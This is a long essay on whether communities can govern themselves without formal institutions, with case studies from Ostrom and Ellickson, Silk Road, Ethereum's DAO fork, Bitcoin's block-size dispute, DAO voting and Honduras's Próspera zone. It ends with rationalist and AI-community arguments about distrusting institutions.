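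Even without plotting, the friends talk between meetings, listen to each other more attentively and interrupt each other less. In the groups Freeman knew, joining the circle might depend on having been to college or being married to a man in the New Left. It also took a lot of free time, so a woman with a full-time job had little chance. Other members could not take away the friends' power because nobody had given it to them. "Structurelessness becomes a way of masking power," Freeman wrote. Journalists who wanted a spokeswoman chose one themselves, and other members then attacked her for speaking on their behalf.

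Freeman thought formal rules would limit informal power, though not eliminate it, and give other members a way to challenge it. She wanted groups to choose people for particular tasks and hold them accountable. She also wanted groups to rotate the tasks, spread authority widely, and share information and equipment.

Jo Freeman's essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* explains that groups without formal structure can work when they have one narrow task, a small and similar membership, constant communication, and few jobs that only one person can do. This usually limits them to about five people, or perhaps fifteen if they divide into overlapping subgroups. A new software project often meets these conditions, so its members may conclude that they don't need rules, even if they soon will. Programmers have noticed the resemblance. A discussion of the same title on a forum for the Haskell programming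 language recommends the essay to people working on the language's shared projects.

Freeman wrote from experience and did not count how many groups failed or compare them with structured ones. Turner's account of the communes is similar, but it covers a similar time and place. The anarchist feminist Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974) that small groups built on trust fight elitism where it starts, in how people treat each other. She may well have been right about small groups of friends. Freeman's stronger point was that such groups could not organise a national campaign and had to follow organisations that could.

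The problem is harder online because software gives its owner unusual power. As Grimmelmann writes in *Now in Print*, "whoever controls the software makes the rules". A town council has to send someone to shut down a meeting, but a website's owner can delete one with a command. Even software designed to prevent abuse leaves room for coercion, because people who want to talk to each other must agree on which software to use. If enough of them later agree to change it, the rest have to follow or lose contact with them. Grimmelmann concludes that software can make coercion more obvious, or require more people to take part in it, but cannot get rid of it.

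*The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) compares Wikipedia with a "wikitorial" that the *Los Angeles Times* published in June 2005, an editorial on the Iraq War that any reader could rewrite. The newspaper did little to moderate it. Vandals filled it with obscenities and pornography, and the newspaper closed it in less than two days. Wikipedia survived, although it used the same kind of software and also let anyone edit. Grimmelmann attributes the difference to moderation, by which he means excluding people, charging for participation, organising content and teaching norms. The wikitorial was a particularly hard case because it was a single page on a very divisive subject, though Wikipedia also has many divisive pages.

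Grimmelmann and Sobel, in *No Mods, No Masters*, argue that every online community above a moderate size tends to develop a bureaucracy, because somebody has to settle members' quarrels. A moderator who knows everyone can rely on judgement, but one who gets thousands of complaints needs written rules, and probably also forms, assistants and a way to appeal. They observe that societies that judged large numbers of disputes have repeatedly developed similar arrangements, from the clerks of England's Court of Chancery to insurance claims departments. They compare this to the way many unrelated animals have evolved a crab-like body.

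Grimmelmann and Sobel argue against the cyberlibertarian hope of replacing moderators with fixed code. The internet's standards body, which has several levels of appeal, fits their argument about large communities well. A group could avoid bureaucracy by splitting up whenever it got too big, but its members would lose the advantages of being in one place. A bureaucracy also doesn't have to be a government. *Content Moderation*, an article on Libertarianism.org, treats moderation as private governance, so a libertarian can accept their whole argument about large communities and still want no state.

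However, private governance can be as hard to challenge as public governance. Monteiro (2026) proposes "platform federalism", in which communities of users would hold most of the authority over moderation and the platform would keep a limited list of powers. Users would bargain collectively with the platform over how to divide that authority. Platforms have little reason to agree to this, so Monteiro suggests that the law could protect them from lawsuits over users' posts only if they agree.

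### Order without the state

Ostrom gave the best-known answer to Olson, whose argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Elinor Ostrom, a political economist, collected cases from around the world of people who shared a fishery, a forest or an irrigation system. Many economists had thought that such people would ruin the resource unless a government took charge of it or somebody divided it into private property. Some groups did ruin it. Others had managed it themselves for centuries, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight principles that the lasting ones tended to follow:

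- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
- The people who check on users are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
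- Outside governments accept the users' right to organise themselves.
- In large systems, small groups belong to larger ones that handle wider problems.

Farmers around Valencia in Spain still rely on local associations to share out the water within each canal. According to Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, a water court has met outside the cathedral on Thursday mornings for at least five centuries to settle disputes between them.

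These groups also found a way for members to enforce the rules themselves with little effort. A farmer waiting for his turn at the canal can see whether the farmer before him is taking too much. Checking takes almost no effort, so it can be worth doing even for a small return. Laboratory experiments support another part of Ostrom's account. Anonymous people who cannot communicate take too much from a shared resource, but letting them talk to each other reduces the waste, even though nothing forces them to keep their promises.

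Ostrom's work is strong evidence against the belief that only a state or private ownership can protect a common resource. It gives little support to anti-institutionalism, because the successful groups she studied had boundaries, inspectors, penalties and courts. They had rejected a distant authority in favour of a local one that rule-breakers could not ignore.

*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) describes much less formal arrangements. In Shasta County, in northern California, the law on stray cattle varies from place to place. In some areas an owner must pay for any damage his cattle do, but in others he usually doesn't have to pay if they wander onto unfenced land. Ellickson, a law professor, interviewed residents, mostly in 1982, and found that this difference had almost no effect on how they settled their disputes. Nearly everyone thought that a good neighbour controls his animals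 regardless of the law, and in most years nobody sued over trespassing cattle.

The residents kept rough mental accounts instead. A farmer who lost some hay would let it go, because the rancher might later help him with a fence or a fire. One man refused compensation for several tons of hay because he preferred to have the other man in his debt. Neighbours who failed to cooperate faced gossip at first. If that didn't work, people might threaten to shoot the neighbour's animals or drive them somewhere inconvenient. One rancher said he had castrated a neighbour's bull after warning a law enforcement official, who promised to have "deaf ears". Ellickson thought fear of such retaliation was one of the main reasons people behaved well.

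This worked because neighbours dealt with each other in many ways and expected to keep doing so for years. It failed with Frank Ellis (a pseudonym), a large rancher and relative newcomer who didn't care what anyone thought of him. His neighbours complained to the cattlemen's association, but that had no effect either. One of them, Doug Heinz, finally sued for $750. Ellis sued back for $11,500, then settled for $400, which his insurance company paid.

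The libertarian economist Caplan (1992) read the book that grew out of this research as showing that "law is unnecessary for order". *Beastly Neighbors*, another review, notes that Ellickson sometimes acknowledges law's influence on informal order. North cited Ellickson approvingly as evidence that informal rules govern most of everyday life, even in modern economies. They disagree more about how widely the ranchers' example applies than about the ranchers themselves.

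In *The Invisible Hook* (2009), the economist Peter Leeson describes how eighteenth-century pirates governed themselves with no state to rely on. Crews wrote down their rules, including how to divide loot and compensate the injured, and everyone had to agree to them before sailing. They elected their captain and could depose him. A separately elected quartermaster handed out food, loot and punishments, so the captain had little chance to cheat the crew. Leeson argues that pirates invented these checks because they could not take each other to court.

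In a 2007 article, Peter Leeson compared Somalia before and after its government collapsed in 1991. Somalis were better off without the government on nearly all of the 18 welfare measures he could compare. That government had been a brutal dictatorship, and Leeson concluded that having no state can be better than having a predatory one, not that it is better than having a good one. This seriously challenges critics who assume that any state is an improvement, but it does not contradict Douglass North, who had also said that states were often the main threat to property.

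### Where the disagreement lies

Both sides accept that people need rules and can often make their own. They disagree about how far this extends, and part of the disagreement is about scale. Villagers can keep track of one another through gossip. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that societies of millions need markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which reduce complicated lives to prices, files and votes and can seem monstrous to the people they harm. Ostrom's alternative was *polycentric governance*, in which many overlapping centres of decision-making keep order instead of one central authority.

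Her research on American police suggests that the best size for an organisation depends on its task. She and her colleagues found no case in which a large central department did better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But cities were more efficient when only a few organisations ran radio communications and crime laboratories. These findings count against both centralising everything and assuming that smaller is always better. Federations of small communities face a further difficulty, according to the Cosmos Institute, because somebody must pay for what they share, set common standards and judge their disputes.

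Anonymity matters separately from market size, since a large market can work well if traders have lasting names and a small one can fail if they don't. Leeson argues that strangers can sometimes earn trust in advance by learning the other group's language or adopting its customs, which would not be worth the trouble for someone who planned to cheat once and leave. This is plausible, but it works by making exit harder. People who want easy exit, strong privacy and trust between strangers may have to give up some of one to get more of the others.

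Unequal power is a harder problem for defenders of stateless order, because informal penalties work best between people who need each other about equally. Ellis could ignore gossip because he needed little from his neighbours. Groups that keep good order among themselves can also be violent towards outsiders. A pirate crew protected its members from their captain but robbed everyone else. The Nuer, a cattle-keeping people in East Africa whom North discusses, kept the peace among themselves without courts or police, partly because every family feared a feud, but they raided other people's cattle. States have the same fault on a larger scale, so stateless groups have to be compared with particular states, not an ideal one.

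The hardest disagreement to settle is whether informal order needs a state to fall back on. Shasta County's ranchers rarely used the courts, but the state recorded who owned their land, and Heinz could sue when all else failed. Officials could also threaten to change the law in an area if a rancher kept letting his cattle stray. Ostrom's principle about outside governments also suggests that informal order needs the state's support, since a fishing village cannot keep strangers out of its waters if the government insists on letting them in.

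But the fact that people can go to court does not prove that courts keep them honest. The ranchers knew little about the details of trespass law, and changes in it did not affect how they treated each other, so the threat of a trespass suit can hardly explain why they behaved well. It is much less clear how they would have behaved if nobody had recorded who owned the land, or if the neighbours who threatened to shoot cattle could have shot the owners without fear of prison. Nearly every modern community that governs itself does so inside a functioning state, so it is difficult to tell how much its success depends on that state.

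## How cryptocurrency projects and start-up societies were governed

Cryptocurrency projects and start-up societies come closer than ranchers or fishing villages to testing whether people can manage without a state, because their founders set out to do without one. Each founder replaced courts and officials with a reputation system, a program or a charter. These mostly handled routine business well, but did worse when people disagreed about something nobody had planned for.

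### Silk Road

Ross Ulbricht opened Silk Road, an online drug market, in early 2011. Buyers paid in Bitcoin and reached the site through software that hid their location. Because they could not sue a seller who cheated them, the site held each payment until the goods arrived and published ratings of every seller, and Ulbricht and his staff settled disputes. Silk Road was a working private institution. According to American Affairs, Ulbricht told an interviewer that it was causing a "monumental shift in the power structure of the world".

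Silk Road's most severe penalty was closing a user's account. That was enough for a dispute over a missing parcel, but it did not stop a vendor who threatened in 2013 to publish other users' names and addresses. Ulbricht alone decided how to respond. He had expected competition to restrain site operators like him, but customers can leave over an abuse only if they know about it, and he did not tell them he was negotiating with supposed hit men.

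In February 2015 a federal jury in New York convicted Ulbricht on all seven counts, which covered drug trafficking, running a continuing criminal enterprise, and conspiracies to launder money, hack computers and sell false identity documents. No count charged him with attempted murder, but prosecutors showed the jury messages about five killings and payments for them totaling about $650,000. The killings apparently never happened. When Judge Katherine Forrest sentenced him to life without parole, she found that he had commissioned them. The law required her to find this only more likely than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a jury needs to convict. An appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence in 2017.

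A separate indictment in Maryland accused Ulbricht of paying to have an employee killed because he suspected him of stealing bitcoin. Prosecutors dropped the charge in 2018 without taking it to trial. The supposed hit man was an undercover drug agent, and the thief was a Secret Service agent who had used the employee's account. Both agents went to prison for stealing during the investigation.

President Trump gave Ulbricht a full pardon on 21 January 2025, after libertarians had campaigned for years for his release. The pardon ended his punishment but did not settle whether he had ordered the killings. It came about through voice, since his supporters lobbied a candidate who then won the election.

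### The DAO

The DAO, launched on the Ethereum blockchain in April 2016, was an investment fund without managers. A blockchain is a record kept in identical copies on many computers, and Ethereum's can also run programs. People sent ether, Ethereum's currency, to The DAO's program and received tokens for voting on which projects to fund. More than 11,000 people put in about $150 million. Under the sale terms, the program's code defined the agreement and prevailed over any description of it in English.

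The DAO's code let an investor who disliked a decision take her share and leave. The program looked up her balance, sent her the ether, and only then set her balance to zero. But the recipient could be another program, which could request the money again as soon as a payment arrived. The balance had not changed yet, so The DAO paid again. An investor entitled to 100 ether who made the request 30 times before the program set her balance to zero would receive 3,000.

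On 17 June someone used this flaw to withdraw 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million. The attacker took it through the process that let investors leave easily, which was central to the fund's design. Another rule held the ether in a new fund for about four weeks, so people had time to argue about what to do.

Those who wanted to reverse the withdrawal called it theft. They pointed out that the ether had not yet mixed with anyone else's, so returning it would not disturb other transactions. They also worried about leaving over 4% of all ether with an attacker, because Ethereum planned to give large holders a role in confirming transactions.

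Opponents of the rescue replied that the investors had agreed to be bound by the code, and the code had allowed the withdrawal. If developers could undo one transaction because enough people disliked it, governments and wealthy losers would ask them to undo others. Some supporters of the rescue had money in The DAO or had helped to launch it, and nobody had rescued the victims of smaller failures. I can't dismiss either side's principle, but only the supporters had an answer for the investors who had lost their money.

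Ethereum had no procedure for deciding such a question, so its supporters improvised one. A website let people vote in proportion to the ether they held. About 87% of the votes favoured reversal, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether. The developers of the main Ethereum program then released a version that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it. They made the reversal the default, but anyone running the program could turn it off.

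Most people accepted the new version when it took effect on 20 July 2016. A minority kept running the old rules, under which the attacker still had the ether, and called their network Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on both networks. Nobody had to accept the reversal, but the dissenters ended up with a much smaller network. Attackers were able to rewrite some of its recent transactions in 2019 and 2020 because a small network costs less to overpower.

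### The Bitcoin block-size dispute

Bitcoin groups transactions into blocks and adds one about every ten minutes. *Miners*, who run powerful computers, compete to add each block, and the winner earns new bitcoin. An early rule limited a block to one megabyte. If a transaction takes 500 bytes, a block holds about 2,000, so Bitcoin can process a little over three transactions a second worldwide.

As Bitcoin became popular, some developers and companies wanted bigger blocks so that more people could use it cheaply. Gregory Maxwell, a leading developer, objected that home computers would no longer keep up with the transaction record, which would leave the network to a few large operators. The dispute was partly about engineering and partly about whether Bitcoin should mainly be a cheap way to pay or a system that no one could control. De Filippi and Loveluck (2016) argue in *The invisible politics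 of Bitcoin* that the participants treated this political choice as a technical one and so never debated it openly.

Bitcoin was governed both by the rules its software applied to users and by the ways people decided what the software should be. The software's rules worked well. If two miners add different valid blocks at the same moment, everyone follows whichever chain grows longer. But that rule can't settle an argument about which blocks are valid, which is what the block-size dispute was about.

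Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, left in 2011 and passed control of the code to Gavin Andresen, who shared it with four others. They had a process for discussing proposals, but it required broad agreement, and in a deadlock they preferred to change nothing. A vote would have needed a list of voters, but Nakamoto had designed Bitcoin so that nobody had to identify themselves, and one person could pose as thousands. The groups involved in Bitcoin could also obstruct one another to some extent.

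| Group | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers | Refuse to change the standard program | Make anyone install a new version |
| Miners | Choose which transactions to add | Make users accept blocks that broke the users' rules |
| Exchanges and wallet companies | Choose which version to sell as "bitcoin" | Stop customers from taking their coins elsewhere |
| Users running the full program | Reject blocks that broke their rules | Add blocks without mining |

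In August 2015 Andresen and another developer, Mike Hearn, released a rival program, Bitcoin XT. It would allow eight-megabyte blocks once miners had marked 75% of the latest 1,000 blocks in its favour. Popular Bitcoin websites banned some of its supporters, and unknown attackers knocked several sympathetic services offline. Few people adopted XT, and Hearn quit. Its most popular successor, Bitcoin Classic, would have allowed two-megabyte blocks and came with a proposed voting process for miners, users and developers, but it also failed.

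In May 2017 more than 50 companies, with miners who controlled over 80% of Bitcoin's computing power, agreed to a compromise in which they would adopt the developers' proposal to make room for more transactions by storing signatures more compactly, and then double the block size. Most of the main developers did not sign the agreement. Meanwhile, some users announced that from 1 August their software would reject blocks from miners who did not support the developers' proposal. Miners adopted the proposal in time, though people still disagree about how much the users' threat influenced them. Supporters of large blocks left on 1 August to start Bitcoin Cash. In November the companies called off the doubling because too many people opposed it.

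A large majority of miners and many of the biggest companies could not change Bitcoin's block size limit, which is good evidence that nobody owned Bitcoin. De Filippi and Loveluck had called its development highly centralised and undemocratic, and the outcome was indeed close to what most of the main developers wanted. But those developers could mostly only refuse changes, and users could have refused any changes the developers made. The delay was expensive for people making small payments, because the average fee briefly reached about $50 in December 2017.

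### Who votes in DAOs

Later projects tried to avoid such deadlocks by agreeing on a voting system in advance. In most decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), each token carries one vote, and holders can lend their votes to a delegate. But founders told Winecoff and Lenhard that they needed to change their technology quickly, which is harder when many people have to agree.

Turnout usually means the share of all tokens that people vote with, so one large holder can raise it more than thousands of small ones. Researchers often measure concentration by counting the smallest number of voters who together hold more than half of the votes. The company Chainalysis reported in 2022 that, across ten large DAOs, less than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. In 2023 the computer scientist Johnnatan Messias and his colleagues found that ten voters held about 58% of the voting power in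 the lending service Compound and 45% in the exchange Uniswap. In Compound, fewer than three voters were enough, on average, to supply half the votes on a proposal.

These figures count accounts rather than people. An exchange's account may hold tokens for thousands of customers, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is. One person with many accounts has the opposite effect. Delegates also represent the people who chose them. Still, these errors would have to be enormous for influence to be close to equal.

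Low turnout let holders of less than 7% of Compound's tokens carry a vote in July 2024. An investor known as Humpy and his allies proposed moving about $24 million of the organisation's tokens into a fund they had designed, and won by 682,191 votes to 633,636. There were 10 million tokens, so turnout was about 13%. Other members called it an attack, but Humpy had followed the rules, and he agreed to cancel the transfer only after the two sides negotiated. Turnout was similar at Uniswap in December 2025, when holders of about an eighth of its tokens approved a major change to its fees almost unanimously.

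As Olson would have expected, someone who holds a thousandth of a per cent of the tokens has little reason to read a long proposal. Shareholders in ordinary companies behave in much the same way, so low turnout does not make DAOs unusually bad. But company law gives small shareholders some protection from large ones, and many DAOs began with no such protection for small token holders.

When anyone can buy votes in a project, someone can take control of it with borrowed money. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, used it to gain a two-thirds majority in a project called Beanstalk, and approved a transfer of the project's money to himself. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

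### Councils, companies and laws

Many projects responded by adding the kinds of institution they had hoped to avoid. Arbitrum, a network that handles Ethereum transactions more cheaply, has an elected council of twelve. In an emergency, nine of them can act immediately, without a public vote that would warn an attacker. Optimism, a competing network, added a second chamber whose members do not get their votes by owning tokens.

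Arbitrum also has a foundation, a legal entity that can sign contracts and hire people. In 2023 the foundation asked token holders to grant it 750 million tokens, and they discovered that it had already begun to spend them. It explained that the vote was meant to ratify a decision already made. Holders voted the proposal down. They could not undo the spending, but in response to their protest the foundation offered separate proposals and limits on its spending.

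American courts gave projects another reason to form legal entities. The founders of a trading service had handed control to its users, partly to avoid regulation. In 2023 a federal judge ruled that the resulting group, Ooki DAO, was an association that the government could sue, and ordered it to pay about $644,000 and shut down. In a related case, another judge let customers who had lost money argue that token holders were partners and therefore personally liable. Wyoming passed a law in 2024 that lets a DAO register as a nonprofit association and gives its members limited liability, which only a state can grant. Uniswap's token holders voted to use the law in 2025.

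The industry has also sought favourable national laws. Fairshake, a political fund financed mainly by the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen's venture firm, spent more than $130 million with its allies on the 2024 elections. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which sets rules for tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar, and the House passed a broader bill on cryptocurrency markets. In an earlier survey, blockchain users preferred working with regulators to avoiding them. Companies that lobby for laws may still distrust government, but they evidently no longer expect to do without it.

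### Seasteads

Some people wanted territory as well as software. Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, co-founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 with money from Peter Thiel, to promote floating communities beyond the reach of governments. The institute signed a preliminary agreement with French Polynesia in 2017, but the plan lapsed after local people objected. In 2019 an American and his Thai partner lived for a few weeks in a floating cabin off Thailand. The Thai government called the cabin a threat to national sovereignty, and the navy towed it away. Entrepreneurs bought a cruise ship in 2020 to house cryptocurrency enthusiasts near Panama, but gave up within months because they could not get insurance. Even at sea, these projects still depended on states and insurers, and none lasted long enough to have an internal dispute worth studying.

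### Próspera

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, got much further because it began with a state's permission. In 2011 the Honduran Congress passed a law creating special regions with their own rules, but the Supreme Court struck it down in October 2012. That December, Congress dismissed four of the court's judges, as Foreign Policy in Focus' *Crypto Bros Are Trying to Bankrupt Honduras for Scuttling Their Private Cities* recounts. In 2013 Congress amended the constitution and passed a new law for zones known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. The court, with new members, upheld the arrangement in 2014.

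ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) gives a neutral account of the zones. They could run most of their own affairs, but national law still governed defence, foreign relations, elections and passports. The American businessman Erick Brimen and his partners formed a company in Delaware in 2017 and applied to create a zone, Próspera, on 188 acres. A national committee approved it the same day. Its charter provided for low taxes, a bill of rights, and its own police, prosecutors and prisons. A private centre incorporated in Texas, which the company set up with several American judges and legal scholars, would arbitrate disputes by default.

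Honduras Próspera Inc. planned to earn money by developing land and charging residents for what its *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025) calls "governance-as-a-service". The company says that it raised over $166 million and that 40% of the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock depends on the zone for its living, but these figures come from its own legal claim. Paul Romer, a Nobel-winning economist who had championed new cities with new rules as a way to help poor countries, was unimpressed. Bloomberg Law's *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare* quotes him as saying that Próspera was "like a gated community".

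The main dispute was over whether Hondurans could abolish the zones once they existed. Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after promising to abolish them, and in April 2022 Congress repealed the ZEDE law. Congress also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but that change needed a second vote in the next session and never took effect. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole framework had been unconstitutional from the beginning.

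The company calls that court "stacked". In Astral Codex Ten's *Prospera Declared Unconstitutional*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the word better fits the earlier court that approved the zones, because conservatives had packed it, while Castro's party filled seats in the routine way. On either view, the zone's legal foundation depended on who had appointed the judges, and its founders, who had wanted to escape Honduran politics, had relied on one side of it to get started.

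Próspera's main defence is a set of treaties. Under the ZEDE law, investors with stability agreements would keep their rights for at least ten years if Congress repealed it. The company's own agreement, which Honduras says does not bind it, ran until 2064 or until ten years after a repeal, whichever came first. Congress repealed the law in 2022, so the agreement would protect the company until 2032. The company claims fifty years because Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors that long in a treaty. It argues that it is owed the same under Honduras's trade agreement with the United States, which requires Honduras to treat American investors no worse than other foreign investors.

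The company took this claim in December 2022 to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body where foreign investors can bring cases against states before panels of arbitrators. Honduras objected that the company should have gone to the Honduran courts first, but the tribunal rejected that objection in 2025. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (March 2026), the arbitrators also refused to hear a new set of objections separately from the rest of the case, including the objection that Próspera was never lawfully established.

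News reports often put the claim at nearly $11 billion, which is about what the company's experts say its original business plan was worth. In October 2025 the company asked for less, either $1.63 billion or the restoration of its rights with compensation for losses so far. Even $1.63 billion is a great deal for Honduras to pay. According to Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation*, a state that loses such a case has no right to appeal.

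Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, which did not end the pending case. A new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID convention again on 6 March 2026. *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (IISD, 2026) reports that he wanted to reassure investors and that human-rights and Indigenous groups objected. Membership resumed on 16 August (El Heraldo, *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto*, 2026). Rejoining did not revive the zones. As of late September, they "remain legally void" (Cruz, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, 2026). But Próspera has not closed. In June, El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) described it as consolidating its hold on land in Roatán, and the company had said in its claim that Honduras had not gone as far as forcing it to close. Its website warns residents and investors of possible expropriation and violence.

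Both sides have a serious argument. Honduras invited these investors and promised them stability. If it can cancel that promise after one election, the next investor will demand much better terms or stay away, as North would have predicted. But North's example was a parliament that restrained a king, whereas the Honduran promise restrained an elected congress, and voters who had never approved the zones would have had to live with them for up to fifty years. A shorter guarantee, with compensation for what investors had actually spent, would have protected both sides better.

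Próspera still relies on institutions, but it has chosen which ones. It prefers an international tribunal to Honduran judges, and a treaty between governments to a vote in the Honduran Congress. Even if it wins its case, it will need states to make Honduras pay.

### The defenders' case

Defenders of these projects can point out that the disputes over Ethereum and Bitcoin ended without violence. In each case, a minority left and kept its money and its rules, which most political minorities cannot do. The smaller networks lost users and security, but their members had chosen that. Splitting was possible because each side could run its own copy of the software. It would not work in Próspera, where two groups cannot both govern the same piece of Roatán.

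Bitcoin has moved money between strangers since 2009 with no company or central bank running it. Hope and Ludlow argue that systems like this are hard to corrupt or destroy because they have no single point of failure. Many of the worst losses happened at ordinary companies built on the network. One of these, the exchange Mt. Gox, collapsed in 2014 after losing 774,000 bitcoins, worth over $450 million at the time. The Bitcoin network kept working, but Mt. Gox's customers had to wait for a Japanese bankruptcy court, and repayments in bitcoin began only in 2024.

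Cryptocurrency projects without a central operator have still had people in charge. In March 2013 two versions of the Bitcoin program accepted different blocks as valid, and the transaction record split into two chains. The automatic rule favoured the longer chain, but many users' software could not read it. Developers asked the largest miners to abandon that chain, and the miners did so within hours. This informal response was sensible, and it worked because a few people knew whom to contact.

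Comparing a ten-year-old project with a court system that has had centuries to fix its mistakes is also unfair. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, lasted only eight years. It required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment, which made it almost impossible to repair, and its replacement took effect under a new rule that required the approval of only nine states. Many DAOs have changed their rules much faster after a failure, but Bitcoin has not. When its users argued in 2025 over how much data unrelated to payments the network should carry, many of them again switched to rival software because there was still no agreed way to decide.

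## Distrust of institutions in AI communities

Many people who worry about advanced AI think the whole world is stuck, much as Bitcoin's users are. Others in AI think governments already decide too much. Both groups tend to have a low opinion of regulators and universities, but they disagree about most other things, including whether anyone should build advanced AI.

### Why rationalists expect institutions to fail

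The rationalist community has the most detailed theory of when to distrust institutions. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) asks when an amateur should expect to do better than established experts. His first example is the price of Microsoft shares. Thousands of well-paid people look for mistakes in that price, and anyone who finds one can make money by correcting it, so an amateur who thinks she has found one is probably wrong.

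In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky argues that a bad policy at the Bank of Japan could last for years, even if many economists could see that it was bad. Only the bank's governors can change the country's money supply, and they earn no bonus if the economy grows. An outsider who knows that they are making a mistake can't profit by fixing it. Yudkowsky sided with bloggers such as the economist Scott Sumner, who said that the bank was creating too little money. In 2013 the bank changed course, and Yudkowsky wrote that the economy then grew by 2.3% after a trend of decline.

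Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures. Japan's output had not been shrinking before 2013, apart from a fall during the global recession. Output grew by about 2% in 2013, and Barnett saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation stayed below the Bank of Japan's 2% target for most of the following decade. The episode therefore no longer shows that an amateur reader of blogs had beaten the experts, though Barnett didn't conclude that printing money was wrong. Yudkowsky's reasoning about incentives explains how a bad policy could survive, but an outsider still needs evidence about a particular policy to show that it is bad.

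His strongest example is the intravenous formula that American hospitals gave some newborn babies for decades. Its only fat was soybean oil, which seems to have damaged their livers. In one small study, 37% of the babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 9% of those on fish oil. For a time, only one hospital in the country could supply the fish-oil formula, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines. The Food and Drug Administration did eventually correct the problem, but very late for these babies, when it approved a fish-oil product in 2018.

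Yudkowsky also warned his readers against assuming the worst. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, he considered the cynical theory that parents don't care about their babies. If that were true, few would make unusual efforts, but some drove for hours every month to buy the fish-oil formula in Boston. "Sloppy cynicism will usually be wrong," he wrote. He also described fearing that his girlfriend was having a stroke while the emergency staff stayed calm, and she turned out to have a migraine. Another time, a dermatologist's cream failed to cure his dandruff, and eight years later he cured it with a shampoo he had found online. A commenter replied that doctors often treat the most likely cause first and rely on patients to come back if the treatment fails. By the time Yudkowsky tried the shampoo, he knew that the cream had failed, which the dermatologist had not known when prescribing it.

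Some of the failures in his book come from a lack of coordination rather than from bad officials. Suppose everyone uses one website for classified adverts, and a better one opens. Each user values the old site at 10 if everybody uses it and the new one at 12 if everybody uses that, and proportionally less if only some people do. The first person to move gives up 10 and gets almost nothing. Moving is worthwhile only after about 45% of users have moved, so everyone may stay on the worse site for ever. This problem is easier to solve than the broken flood wall because nobody has to be fined. An organisation that everyone listened to could get people to move at the same time by naming a date.

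### Moloch and the gardener

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the community's best-known essay on such traps, which he named after a demon in an Allen Ginsberg poem. He imagines a country where everyone gives themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kills anyone who refuses. Everyone hates the rule but obeys it for fear of the others. His real examples include arms races and scientists who keep using poor statistical methods because anyone who switched alone would publish fewer striking results. In each case, people give up something they value because they would otherwise lose to competitors who had given it up.

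Alexander is not a libertarian. He had already written a long critique of libertarianism before *Meditations on Moloch*, where he said that a story about fish farmers polluting a shared lake was the core of his objection to it. He distrusts both markets and legislatures because the people in them respond to incentives nobody chose. May and Barlow expected good order to emerge once governments withdrew, but Alexander expected things to get steadily worse.

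Alexander also distrusted central authority. He wrote that perfect coordination from above carries the risk of a Stalin, while complete freedom from authority leaves people in every trap. But in the end, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recounts, he wanted to "install a Gardener over the entire universe", meaning a superintelligent AI that would protect human values from competition. Carlsmith shares much of the worry about AI but says this plan accepts a substantial risk of tyranny. He points out that people learned to value checks and balances, individual rights and pluralism partly by seeing what happened when rulers like Stalin had too much control.

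Alexander suggested that a monarch stands outside all competition, but real monarchs depend on generals and officials who might replace them. A machine might not need generals, but somebody would have to build it first, probably while competing with others. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects to the assumption that people are entirely selfish, and suggests that there would be much more hope even if people were 95% selfish. The irrigation associations and fisheries that Ostrom studied support this reply, because their members escaped such traps without a ruler above them. But these were small groups whose members could watch one another, which is much harder for rival countries and AI companies.

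### Heroic responsibility

Yudkowsky's most popular account of personal duty is in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction. In one scene, Harry tells Hermione that informing a teacher about bullying doesn't finish her job. He says she is still responsible if the teacher fails to stop it, and that "someone else being in charge isn't an excuse". LessWrong's reference page on *Heroic Responsibility* defines it as a responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it on to others.

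In LessWrong's 2022 survey, 51 people (29%) said they had found the site through the novel, more than through any other route. The novel's young readers learn that reporting a problem to the authorities is only a first step. That lesson is reasonable when a school ignores bullying, but riskier when the person taking over has misunderstood the problem, as Yudkowsky had in the emergency room.

LessWrong users have argued about the idea in the comments on a post also called *Heroic Responsibility*. One cited E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk in the 1890s who noticed that his company's ships took guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber. He worked out that the rubber came from forced labor and campaigned to end it, although nobody would have considered this his job. Another gave Yudkowsky as the obvious example, because he saw that nobody in government was going to protect the world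 from dangerous AI and spent his career trying to do it.

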